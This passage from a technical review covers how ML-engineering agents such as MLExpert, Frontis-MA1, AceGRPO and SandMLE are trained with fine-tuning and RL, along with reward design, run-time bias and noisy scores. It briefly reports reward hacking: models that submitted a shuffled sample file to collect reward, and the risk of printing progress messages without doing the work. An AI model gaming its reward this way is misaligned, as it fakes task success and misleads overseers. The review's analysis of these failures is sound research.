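If $d$ was above 0.05, they cut the run shortly after submission $j^*$. Otherwise, they kept it up to around the last submission. Suppose the standings are 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.62. The average after the peak is 0.61, so $d = (0.70 - 0.61)/0.70 \approx 0.13$, and the example ends soon after the second submission. Any mistakes before the peak stay in the example, along with their repairs.

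Du and colleagues also used the opening part of a run as a separate example if the run's first complete program worked and had a standing of at least 0.4. These examples teach the model to start well, and the longer ones teach it to keep improving.

### One reward for all decisions between two results

In the RL stage, MLExpert runs its own experiments. Each result depends on everything the model has done since the previous one, which might include reading a log, analysing the data and making several edits. Du and colleagues treat all these decisions as one window and give them the same reward:

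| Outcome of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error caused by the model | −1.0 |
| No such error, but no predictions that can be scored | −0.6 |
| Valid predictions below the medal threshold | −0.4 + $T$ |
| Bronze or silver level | 1.0 + $T$ |
| Gold level | 2.0 + $T$ |

The trend term $T$ is 0.2 if the score is better than that of the previous valid submission and −0.2 if it is worse. It is 0 if the score is unchanged or there was no earlier valid submission.

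The reward multiplies the update directly, without the baseline that REINFORCE normally subtracts. Training therefore makes decisions more likely if their reward is positive and less likely if it is negative, whatever the model usually achieves on that task. The reward mostly reflects the quality of the current program, including what earlier windows contributed, and only slightly reflects whether the latest decisions helped. For example, if the model greatly improves a poor program but just misses bronze, the reward is −0.2, so training discourages those decisions. If the model slightly damages a gold-level program that stays at gold level, the reward is 1.8, so training encourages those decisions.

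The advantage is that feedback arrives after every experiment instead of once at the end of a long run.

### How much each stage added

Du and colleagues measured the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite after each stage, and also tried other forms of RL starting from the same fine-tuned model. These are averages over three evaluations, with standard errors:

| Model | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | 37.9% ± 5.5 |
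| After general fine-tuning | 47.0% ± 1.5 |
| After fine-tuning on teachers' experiments | 62.1% ± 1.5 |
| After RL with window rewards (MLExpert) | 72.7% ± 2.6 |
| *Other forms of RL* | |
| GRPO, one reward per run | 56.1% ± 5.5 |
| PPO-style, one reward per run | 60.6% ± 4.0 |
| Window rewards without the trend term | 66.7% ± 3.0 |
| Window rewards without policy correction | 65.2% ± 5.5 |

Fine-tuning added 24.2 points and RL added another 10.6, equivalent to a little over two of the 22 tasks. The RL gain is about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, although a standard error based on three evaluations is rough.

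GRPO compares each run's reward with those of other runs on the same task, and the PPO-style method uses the run's final reward directly. Neither improved on the fine-tuned model. Window rewards beat both methods by 12 to 17 points, at least about 2.5 standard errors, so rewarding the model after each experiment seems to help.

The benefit is less certain for the trend term and for the policy correction, which adjusts for text that an earlier version of the model wrote. Removing either one lowered the medal rate by 6 to 8 points, but both differences are within 1.6 standard errors.

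Most of the improvement remained when MLExpert used Claude Code instead of the specialised harness. Medals also improved, with the share of gold rising from 22.7% to 50.0%. RL may help the model most later in a search. In a competition to identify birds from recordings, the fine-tuned model and MLExpert began with similar programs. The fine-tuned model improved from 0.60 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while MLExpert improved from 0.58 to 0.964. Du and colleagues chose this single example as an illustration.

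### Does the training transfer?

MLExpert also improved on three kinds of task outside Kaggle. On NatureBench Lite, where agents try to match published scientific results, MLExpert matched the published result on seven of the ten tasks, compared with four for the base model. It beat the published result by more than 10% on five tasks, while the base model did so on none. However, these tasks were fairly close to the fine-tuning data, which included 224 runs on tasks built in a similar way from other papers.

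In a better test of transfer, the model wrote a program that guides a small, fixed language model through problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. The model developed the program on problems from 2025, and Du and colleagues tested it on problems from three other years. The starting program solved 20.0% of those problems, the base model's version 23.3%, the fine-tuned model's 38.1% and MLExpert's 43.7%. Each result comes from only one optimised program. MLExpert's version also called the small model 8.4 times per problem, compared with 3.5 for the fine-tuned model's, so some of its gain over the fine-tuned model's version may come from extra computation.

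On 12 tasks from MLS-Bench-Lite, each about improving one component of an algorithm, MLExpert averaged 0.425, compared with 0.322 for the base model. It did better on ten tasks and worse on one. Four tasks account for 87% of the total gain.

### Turning a tree into a sequence

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, an earlier 35-billion-parameter model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where MLExpert's developers also work. Its teachers used a harness that, like MLExpert's, has a tree of programs. Each training example is a sequence of messages that records the teacher's actions, the results, the links between programs and each change to the chosen answer. A model trained on these sequences can therefore learn when to return to an older program, as well as how to edit it.

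The developers first replayed the teachers' runs with each task's own scoring code. They kept the runs with valid and competitive submissions and removed stretches where the work was getting worse.

Fine-tuning on about 100,000 runs from many fields, not just machine learning, raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 24.2% to 39.4%. A final stage distilled several teacher models into one and raised the rate to 43.9%. The teachers specialised in web search, science, following instructions and using tools, and none specialised in machine learning engineering. The final 4.5-point gain equals one task, and may be a side effect of the other training or chance.

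### A teacher that scores the student's own work

The laboratory's next model, *Sage-A1.5* (2026), reaches 65.2%. Its machine learning teacher is probably MLExpert, since the two have the same training method and identical scores.

The student learns some basic tool use from examples, then carries out its own runs. At each token, the teacher calculates which tokens it would have considered likely in the same situation. Training reduces the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

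$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_t \,\Vert\, p_t^{\mathrm{T}}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ contains the student's probabilities, $p_t^{\mathrm{T}}$ contains the teacher's, and $N$ is the number of tokens the student wrote. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical.

In this method, called on-policy distillation, the teacher judges the steps the student takes in its own runs. This helps when the student makes a mistake that the teacher never would, because the teacher's own runs contain no example of how to recover. The teacher can also give feedback before an experiment finishes. The student ended up 7.5 points below its teacher, although it also has to handle search, software and scientific tasks.

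### Training the operators

In Frontis-MA1, an external evolutionary search chooses the branch. Yang and colleagues train the model only to draft, improve, debug and combine programs, so that it performs these operations better when the search uses it.

The fine-tuning data consist of 26,259 examples. About two-thirds are complete programs, with at most the four best-scoring programs per task from each round of collection. The rest are single steps from search trees that the model GLM-4.7 grew. An improvement qualifies if it scores higher than its parent, and a combination if it scores higher than both parents. The resulting program must also reach medal level. When a change needed several repairs, another language model judged which steps had contributed to the final program. Of all the examples, 74.0% are drafts, 16.5% are repairs and only 6.6% are improvements.

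In the RL stage, the model writes 16 programs for the same prompt. If program $i$ has reward $r_i$, its weight in the update is approximately

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the update favours the best programs. The exponential gives an excellent program much more weight than one that merely works, which suits a search that keeps only its best result.

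After fine-tuning and RL, the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite with the same search rose from 39.4% to 60.6% for a 35-billion-parameter model and from 34.8% to 53.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model. This main comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and RL. The larger model reached 71.2% with an enhanced search that adds parallel workers and lessons from other competitions.

RL also taught some models to cheat. On hard tasks, early models took the sample file that shows the format for predictions, shuffled its values and submitted it. So Yang and colleagues had another model inspect each program before it runs. If that model finds such a trick, the program doesn't run and gets a reward of −0.5.

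### A small model that learns one step at a time

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on only nine tasks. It first imitated 10,000 runs by GPT-4o-mini. In the RL stage, each attempt starts from a point in one of those runs, and the model takes a single action. If an edit runs successfully, the reward is

$$\frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}}$$

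where $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the starting program's score and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. Errors and invalid actions get −1, and neutral actions such as reading a file get 0. This reward measures only what the latest action changed, whereas MLExpert's mostly measures how good the program is overall.

On ten new tasks, the fine-tuned model's average improvement over the starting program was close to zero. After RL, the average improvement was 15.9%, compared with 2.9% when the model had to complete whole runs during RL. Two tasks account for 79% of the total improvement, so the average doesn't represent a typical task well.

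### Learning from a teacher or from its own search

A model can acquire existing skills efficiently by imitating a stronger one. This doesn't show that the strongest model could improve in the same way, because it has no better model to imitate. In Anthony and colleagues' work on Hex, the network improved without a stronger model by learning from the results of its search.

| System | Whose work it imitated | What it learned from its own attempts |
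|---|---|---|
| MLExpert | GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max | RL after each experiment |
| Agents-A1 | Teacher models | No RL on machine learning experiments |
| Sage-A1.5 | Teacher models | An MLExpert-like teacher scored its runs |
| Frontis-MA1 | Mostly GLM-4.7 | RL on single operators |
| ML-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | RL on single steps from the teacher's runs |

Frontis-MA1's data include a little self-imitation. The 30-billion-parameter model's own base wrote 651 of the examples, about 2.5% of the total.

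The RL stages are the best evidence that these models can learn from their own experiments. Some models also outperformed their teachers. Both versions of Frontis-MA1 beat GLM-4.7, which had a medal rate of 51.5% with the same search. MLExpert scored close to its main teacher, GLM-5.2, before RL and above it afterwards. GLM-5.2 scored 59.1% to 66.7% in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the comparison is rough because MLExpert had a much more powerful graphics processor. A model can also beat its teacher's average through imitation alone if it trains only on the teacher's best attempts.

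Training a model on its own attempts may still depend on an earlier imitation stage. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and applied RL to an ordinary instruction-following model, its performance rose by about 13% on the training tasks but fell by about 12% on new ones. A stronger base model might not have this problem.

A full amplify-then-distill loop would search again with the improved model. None of these five systems repeats the stages in separate rounds, so their results don't show whether a second round would add as much as the first. RL does something similar in small steps, since each update changes the model that runs the next experiments. Frontis-MA1 comes closest to the full loop, because it stores programs in a database during RL and later attempts start from them. Yang and colleagues cite a separate 2025 method, by Pourcel and colleagues, that does alternate rounds of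 evolutionary search and fine-tuning.

### When a lucky program becomes an example

Selecting programs by their scores also lets some into the training data by luck. Suppose a search produces 16 programs for a task, and the noise in their scores is twice as large as the real differences between them ($s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$ point). By the winner's curse formula, the best score is on average about 2.0 points above the mean, but the program that got it is only about 0.4 points better than average. The model then learns to imitate this program as if it were the best of the 16.

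If programs score well purely by random luck, training on them does limited damage. The lucky programs have little in common across thousands of tasks, so they mainly weaken the benefit of selection. The damage is greater if one kind of program gets lucky more often than others, as networks that train unstably do. Programs that exploit leaked labels have a similar advantage. The model would learn to write more of both kinds, and if search and training are repeated, the next search would start with more of them to choose from.

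Single steps are especially vulnerable to noise in the scores. If an edit has no effect and the scores before and after it are equally noisy, the new program will score higher than its parent about half the time. A rule that accepts any improvement would turn such edits into training examples. Yang and colleagues' requirement that the result reach medal level doesn't solve this, because the parent may already have been at that level.

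MLExpert's rule for cutting off runs can also discard good work when a submission scores high by luck. For example, noise could give four equally good submissions standings of 0.70, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.65. The last three average 0.65, so $d$ is about 0.07, and the rule discards them even though they are as good as the first.

Noise affects MLExpert's RL stage most at the medal threshold, where a tiny difference in score can raise the reward from −0.4 to 1.0. The trend term has no margin for noise either, so a change with no real effect can gain or lose 0.2 by chance. After a lucky score, the next result will probably be lower, and the model may be penalised for a reasonable decision.

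MLExpert and Frontis-MA1 both use hidden labels and separate scoring code to choose examples, but a program can still score well by luck. A more direct remedy would be to retrain each selected program with a new random seed and keep it only if it still does well. If a search keeps four programs out of 16, this adds about 25% to the number of runs. For single steps, the developers could also require an improvement larger than the measured noise.

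## What do slow and uneven experiments do to training?

Slow experiments limit how much a model can learn from its own attempts, and uneven run times can teach it to write fast programs instead of good ones. Researchers have tried correcting for run time, shrinking the datasets, and training on single steps instead of whole attempts. Many systems keep training while experiments are running, but the model then learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

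### What one training example costs

In RL, the model usually makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt takes several steps. According to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, the execution time for one training example grows as

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{steps} \times \text{run time}$$

Eight attempts of 20 steps take 40 minutes at 15 seconds a step, 8.9 hours at 200 seconds a step, and 160 hours at one hour a step. Two hundred seconds is realistic for fairly simple programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code for 60 MLE-bench tasks, the average run took 196 seconds.

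Extra machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computing time. Eight machines can run the eight attempts in parallel, but the steps within each attempt have to run in order, so an attempt with twenty 200-second steps still takes 67 minutes. Each update to the model also normally uses many training examples.

### Why training favours fast programs

If training waits for every experiment to finish, most machines sit idle while the slowest programs run. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the model as results arrive. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found that asynchronous training makes a model drift towards programs that run quickly. In the competition about requests for free pizza, their model settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is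 chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose that one machine keeps running one-minute programs and another keeps running hour-long ones. The first machine returns sixty results for every one from the second, so the fast programs get sixty times as many updates. More generally, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $x$, and let $\Delta t_x$ be its run time. If $\pi(x)$ is also the share of machine time that goes to $x$, the number of results in a period $T$ is

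$$n_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

Each result contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,A_x$ to the update, where the advantage $A_x$ measures how much better than expected the program did. The total contribution of $x$ is therefore

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,A_x$$

Yang and colleagues' correction multiplies each result by its run time. The two $\Delta t_x$ terms cancel, and the total depends only on how often the model chooses the program and how well the program does:

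$$G'_x = \pi(x)\,T\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,A_x$$

Suppose each one-minute program has an advantage of 0.1 and a one-hour program has an advantage of 1. In an hour, the sixty fast results contribute $60 \times 0.1 = 6$ and the slow result contributes 1. Weighting each result by its run time in minutes leaves the fast total at 6 but raises the slow result's contribution to 60. In practice, the system divides each run time by the batch average to keep the updates from becoming too large.

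The correction makes the update noisier, because one slow result now counts as much as sixty fast ones. By a standard formula for weighted averages, these 61 results carry about as much information as four equally weighted results. A lucky score on a slow program could therefore change the model a lot.

The derivation also depends on how the system collects results. If every machine finishes one program before drawing the next, and training uses every result, fast and slow programs come back as often as the model chooses them, so there is no long-run bias to correct. Yang and colleagues instead start more programs than they need and update the model as soon as 128 have finished, which can create a stronger bias than the formula implies. If they started 256 and half were fast, all 128 results could come from fast programs. Run-time weights can't correct for slow programs that are missing from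 the batch.

This may be one reason the correction only partly worked. With it, the model found slower but better programs, including one for the pizza task that ran for 115 seconds and scored 0.66. But average run times still tended to fall during training.

### Partial credit for programs that fail late

A program that trains a good model and then saves its predictions in the wrong place gets no score, just like a program that crashes while loading the data. If both get the same reward, the model writing the programs can't learn that the first was nearly right. It may also learn to avoid the difficult steps. In a competition to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, Yang and colleagues' model stopped using machine learning and wrote a program that used a hand-coded similarity measure to search each test tweet for a phrase.

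Their remedy is to reward progress through the program. Before each run, a separate copy of the original language model inserts print statements such as "loaded data" and "trained model" after the corresponding steps. A program that fails gets −10 plus 0.1 for each of these messages in its output, up to seven. A crash just after the program imports its libraries gets −9.9, while a crash after it has made its predictions can get −9.3. Working programs receive their actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

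The copy that inserts the messages doesn't learn during training. If the trained model inserted them itself, it could collect the rewards by printing messages without doing the work. On the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues plot the comparison, average scores rose faster with partial credit. Training runs without it failed more often to produce any valid solution.

Partial credit differs from MLExpert's window rewards, which give feedback after each experiment but treat every crash caused by the model alike.

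### A small trained model against larger prompted ones

With both changes, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 12 MLE-bench tasks. They compared it with larger models that used AIDE without further training. The trained model scored 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat it on 9 of the 12 tasks. They report that it did best of all the models on 8 tasks, but it has the top score on only 7 in their table.

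This is an impressive result for such a small model, but the comparison favours it in several ways:

- Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, using eight GPUs for one to three days. That is 192 to 576 GPU-hours per task, and they did not test whether a model trained on one task improves on another.
- They chose tasks on which the original small model could already write at least one working program in 128 attempts.
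- The reward came from the benchmark's own grader, and the final result is the best of 128 programs according to the same grader. AIDE had to choose its program without test scores.
- The baselines come from 2024, and the best agents now win medals about ten times as often on the full benchmark as AIDE did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Training a model on a single task in this way is more like running a long search than teaching it general skills. The model's weights store what it learned from earlier attempts, whereas AIDE stores the programs themselves in a tree. Such training can still be useful to someone who cares about one task and has the compute.

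### Charging the model for time

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, treat run time as a cost. Their method aims for the highest reward per unit of time, and it replaces a program's reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r = r - \rho\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the run time and $\rho$ is the price of time. Suppose a quick program scores 0.64 in one minute and a slow one scores 0.90 in ten:

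| Price per minute | Quick program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.64 | 0.00 | −5.50 |

The right penalty per minute is the best reward rate the model could achieve, which is unknown at the start. Tian and Yang show that repeated estimation can find it. With a penalty of 0, the slow program looks best, and it earns 0.09 per minute. Raising the penalty to 0.09 makes the quick program look best, and it earns 0.64 per minute. At 0.64, the quick program still looks best, so the penalty stops changing. In real training, the method estimates the penalty from recent attempts and uses a value near the top of the plausible range.

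A program that crashes instantly uses almost no time, so it could get a better reward than a working program that takes a while. Tian and Yang therefore give each failure −10 and count it as having used the full time limit.

Duration weighting is meant to remove an accidental preference for fast programs, so that the model learns to write the slow program if it scores higher. The reward-rate method instead adds a deliberate preference for speed, and in this example it teaches the model to write the fast program.

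Reward per unit of time is a sensible measure when rewards add up, as they do for a machine that makes parts. In a Kaggle competition, only the best program counts, so ten programs that each score 0.64 are worth no more than one. Quick experiments are still valuable early in a search because they leave time for more attempts, but this measure can undervalue a slow program that would win.

Tian and Yang tested the method with Qwen3.5-4B on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite. For the same time budget, its average score was 19.2% better than with ordinary RL, after they dropped the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. They measured the average score of the programs, not the best one. On a task to identify who wrote horror stories, ordinary RL produced a program that ran for 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the reward-rate program ran for 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

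Each program had two CPUs and a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 on four tasks, and the prompt encouraged the model to use only part of the data. These conditions favored fast programs and made large neural networks largely impractical, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on tasks that need hours of training.

On the NanoGPT speedrun, where speed is the goal, Tian and Yang report an 85.7% advantage over ordinary RL, measured by how far the final loss fell below the contest's target. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time penalty, because the two versions also calculated the basic reward differently. The small model only proposed changes, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote the code.

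### Training on tiny datasets

*Synthetic Sandbox* describes SandMLE, a system that shortens the experiments themselves. Its developers at Meta found that most of the run time goes into processing data. Their 60 original MLE-bench tasks average about 4 million examples, so they generated new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each.

Using a small sample of a real competition would be simpler, but it would change the test set, and the medal thresholds from the human leaderboard would no longer apply. SandMLE instead has language models create each task in four stages:

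1. Take the structure of a real task, move it to a new subject, and add a difficulty such as blurred images.
2. Write code that generates the data and labels according to a hidden rule, then run simple solutions to set the score thresholds.
3. Write a scoring program and test it.
4. Write the task description.

One original task was to identify animals in photographs. The new version has 147 artificial images of road damage, with motion blur that gets worse from frame to frame. Of 1,200 initial tasks, 912 passed all the checks, and 848 of these went into training. Average run time fell from 196 to 14 seconds.

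The reward gives credit for a valid submission and for reaching the median, bronze, silver and gold levels. These are the medal rates on the real tasks of MLE-bench Lite, using the simple ReAct design:

| Model size | Original | Fine-tuned | SandMLE | Relative gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.6% | 13.6% | 22.7% | 66.9% |
| 14 billion | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 24.7% |
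| 30 billion | 13.6% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 20.3% |

The large relative gains amount to only two extra medals for the smallest model and one for each of the others. The fine-tuning baseline was also weak, since it used Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at only 60 tasks. A larger test on 62 other competitions gives better evidence of transfer. The 30-billion-parameter model's score relative to human entrants rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one harness, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with AIDE.

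Some skills should transfer well from tiny datasets to large ones. A model can learn to read a task description, produce predictions in the right format, repair errors and check a score before deciding what to do next. The 30-billion-parameter model's results are consistent with this. Before training, 15 of its 22 submissions were valid and three won medals. Afterwards, all 22 were valid and six won medals. If valid submissions had kept winning medals at the original rate, the model would have won about 4.4, so the increase in valid submissions could explain roughly half of the gain.

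Skill at choosing the right model is less likely to transfer from tiny tasks to larger ones. A large network may lose to a simple method on 147 images and still beat it easily on 100,000, a problem that also affects proxy runs that use less data. The best learning rate, amount of regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) and training time can also change with dataset size. Tiny tasks give little practice in managing memory, stopping a poor run early or planning a three-hour experiment.

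Small test sets also make the reward noisy. With 30 test examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 7.3 points, so chance could easily move a program across a medal threshold. And because language models generated the hidden rules, the trained model may learn to look for the kinds of patterns that language models generate.

SandMLE doesn't remove the bias towards speed either. During training it ignores any attempt in which a program runs for more than 90 seconds, so the model isn't penalized for slow programs, but it also can't learn when they work. In the final evaluation, programs may run for four hours. A useful experiment would be to train the same model on small, medium and large versions of the same tasks to see which lessons still hold as the tasks get larger.

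### Reusing every step

Another way to save time is to train on one step at a time. Eight attempts at a single 200-second step take 27 minutes, compared with 8.9 hours for eight attempts of 20 steps. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this and turns each result into a new training task, which is to repair the program if it crashed or improve it if it worked. The model can therefore practise the later stages of a search without repeating the earlier ones.

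This quickly creates more tasks than the system can afford to run. Many are also useless for GRPO, the form of RL it uses, which compares eight attempts at the same task. If all eight crash or all eight do equally well, there is nothing to compare. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer tasks with a high value of

$$P = \sigma \times (1-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward of the latest attempts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. They also put limits on both factors. The maximum reward is 1, so $1-\mu$ measures the room for improvement:

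| Rewards of eight attempts | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at 0, four at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Four at 0.7, four at 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| All 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of choosing a task is proportional to $e^{P/\tau}$, and tasks from the last ten rounds get a lower weight. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.1 as tasks accumulate. The second task in the table is 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as the first when $\tau = 1$, and 11 times as likely when $\tau = 0.1$.

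Evaluation noise can also produce a wide spread of rewards, so the rule may favour tasks with unreliable scores. Because each reward depends only on the next program, the model gets no credit for a crude program that would lead to an excellent one several steps later.

The results on MLE-bench Lite are nevertheless strong:

| Version of the 30-billion-parameter model | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 27.3% |
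| Ordinary GRPO | 34.9% |
| Fine-tuned on successful steps from AceGRPO's training | 36.4% |
| AceGRPO without reusing intermediate states | 45.5% |
| AceGRPO without its choice of tasks | 42.7% |
| Full AceGRPO | 51.5% |

The original and full versions ran three times each, and the gain of 24 points is almost four times its standard error. The contribution of each component is less certain. If the other versions vary as much as the full one, the gaps of 6 and 9 points are only about one standard error. The trained model also reached its first valid submission in 3.7 steps on average, down from 18.5.

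Even with single steps, experiments took most of the GPUs. Cai and colleagues used 80 consumer GPUs to run programs and 16 more powerful ones to train the model, for two days. With 400 updates of 64 programs each, programs could average at most nine minutes of GPU time. Many useful programs can run in that time, but some competitions need hours.

### Learning from an older model's attempts

AceGRPO trains asynchronously, so the model keeps changing while its experiments run. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines policy lag as the number of updates since the model version that made an attempt. AceGRPO makes an update about every seven minutes, so a one-minute program would usually return before the next update, while an hour-long program would have a policy lag of about eight updates. Slow programs can therefore be more out of date in the training data, as well as rarer.

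Old attempts can mislead because the current model might no longer make them. The usual correction multiplies an attempt's effect on training by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{probability under the current model}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote it}}$$

Systems normally calculate this ratio for each token. If the old model gave a token a 20% chance and the current one gives it 10%, the token gets half the weight. Very large ratios make the update unstable, so many methods limit them.

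A small lag may do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), a study of a system for training language models, 58.9% of up-to-date answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers that were one update old. The older answers were also 47% longer, and long answers are more likely to be unfinished when an update occurs. The gap in accuracy disappeared on equally difficult problems, which shows that the older answers were as good, but not that a model learns as much from them.

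A large lag is more dangerous. In *GAC* (2026), which tested language models on reasoning problems, ordinary GRPO performed worse as the data got older and collapsed at a lag of 32. At a lag of 16, a method that adjusts the updates reached 53.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for training on up-to-date data. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that the largest safe learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval between synchronisations. If the model that makes the attempts gets new weights half as often, the learning rate may have to be halved. The lower rate would offset some of the benefit of collecting data faster.

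These experiments used language tasks, not machine learning programs. Cai and colleagues didn't compare asynchronous training with a synchronous version, so we don't know how much the lag hurt AceGRPO's results. The method's large gain shows only that the lag didn't prevent learning.

The simplest remedy is to set a maximum lag, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a tight limit can force training or the collection of new attempts to wait. Discarding late results instead would bring back the bias towards fast programs. At AceGRPO's pace, a limit of four updates would exclude every program that runs for more than about half an hour.

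Developers of large language models have a similar problem with long answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short answers finish first and dominate the early training batches. Its developers discard some of these early answers and ignore tokens that are too old. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) collects several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, sorts them by length, and draws from each length group. Sorting a machine learning agent's attempts by run time in the same way would put slow programs in every batch, if training waits long enough for some of them to finish.

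## Does training on experiment results raise the best result or only the average?

In January 2026, Si and colleagues tried search and RL on the same two research problems. Search found solutions much better than the starting programs. RL raised the average quality of the model's ideas but did not improve the best ones. Later experiments suggest that this is partly because the usual training objective rewards the average result, and that training can raise the best result with an objective that rewards it.

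### Two problems and an automated executor

One problem is a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The starting program trains a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs. It takes 35.9 minutes to reach a validation loss of 3.28, where a lower loss means better predictions of held-out text. The other problem is to improve a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The model trained by the starting program reaches 48.0% accuracy.

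The speedrun normally measures the time needed to reach a fixed loss. Si and colleagues gave every experiment 25 minutes and used 1/loss as the reward, so that all runs would take about the same time. They measured the time to reach a loss of 3.28 only for the best solution. The mathematics experiments also have a fixed run time, and their reward is the highest validation accuracy reached during training.

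The proposal model writes an idea in plain language instead of a complete program. An automated executor turns the idea into an experiment in three steps:

1. The implementer has a language model write ten versions of the code change. The model can revise a version up to twice if it doesn't fit the starting program, and the implementer keeps the first version that fits.
2. The scheduler finds free GPUs for the changed program.
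3. The worker runs the program and uploads the results.

Whether an idea runs successfully depends heavily on the model that writes the code. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when it implemented them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

### Ten rounds of search

The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for the mathematics problem and 80 for the speedrun. All the ideas in the first round were new. In the second round, half were variants that combined the strengths of earlier successes. For the other half, the model received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The share of variants grew as the search went on.

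| | Starting program | Best search result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Speedrun (time to target) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy comes from the leaderboard of a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. The search beat the best student by 0.6 points, but this lead is not meaningful. The individual accuracies that Si and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 validation problems and a standard error of about 2 points. The search also chose its winner from 500 ideas using the same problems, which biases the winner's accuracy upward (the winner's curse). The gain of 21 points over the starting program is far too large for sampling error or this bias to explain.

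The search nearly halved the training time on the speedrun, but the best human program, which people had refined for a long time, was still about nine times faster.

Si and colleagues ran the search separately with three models:

| Model | Best accuracy, mathematics | Best loss, speedrun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 3.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 3.208 |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 3.170 |

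Only Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds, and it found its best speedrun solution in the last one. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early, but Sonnet 4.5 still found the best mathematics solution, by the third round. It discovered that a simpler policy gradient, without GRPO's probability ratios and the limits on them, worked better in this setting, and then tuned the hyperparameters. About 41% of its ideas for this problem only changed hyperparameters, compared with 4–5% for the other two models.

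Search also beat best-of-N when Si and colleagues compared them on the speedrun with GPT-5, using the same number of ideas for each. The two methods were about level after 80 ideas, but search was clearly ahead after 160 and 240. Seeing earlier results evidently helped, although the comparison covers only one model, one problem and three rounds.

### RL raised only the average

For the RL experiments, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO. The prompt contained the starting program and asked for an idea to improve it. In each round, the model wrote 256 ideas for the mathematics problem or 128 for the speedrun. Each speedrun experiment used eight GPUs, so running a whole round in parallel took 1,024 GPUs. A failed experiment got a reward of 0.

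| Problem | Rounds | Average reward at the start | Average reward at the end | Best reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 | No clear upward trend |
| Speedrun | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 | No clear upward trend |

Much of the gain in the average may come from fewer failures. On the speedrun, the starting program would earn a reward of 1/3.255, or about 0.307. If every working idea earned about that much, the averages would mean that 63% of ideas worked at the start of training and 80% at the end. Si and colleagues convert the averages into losses of 5.150 and 4.066, but these figures are misleading because the averages include the zeros for failed runs.

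The ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 speedrun ideas were one of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. One change is to replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of rescaling the values inside a network. The other is to evaluate the network with a moving average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones. Averaging weights is a good idea, and the best speedrun solutions from all three searches include it, but they combine it with many other changes.

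### Why safe ideas won

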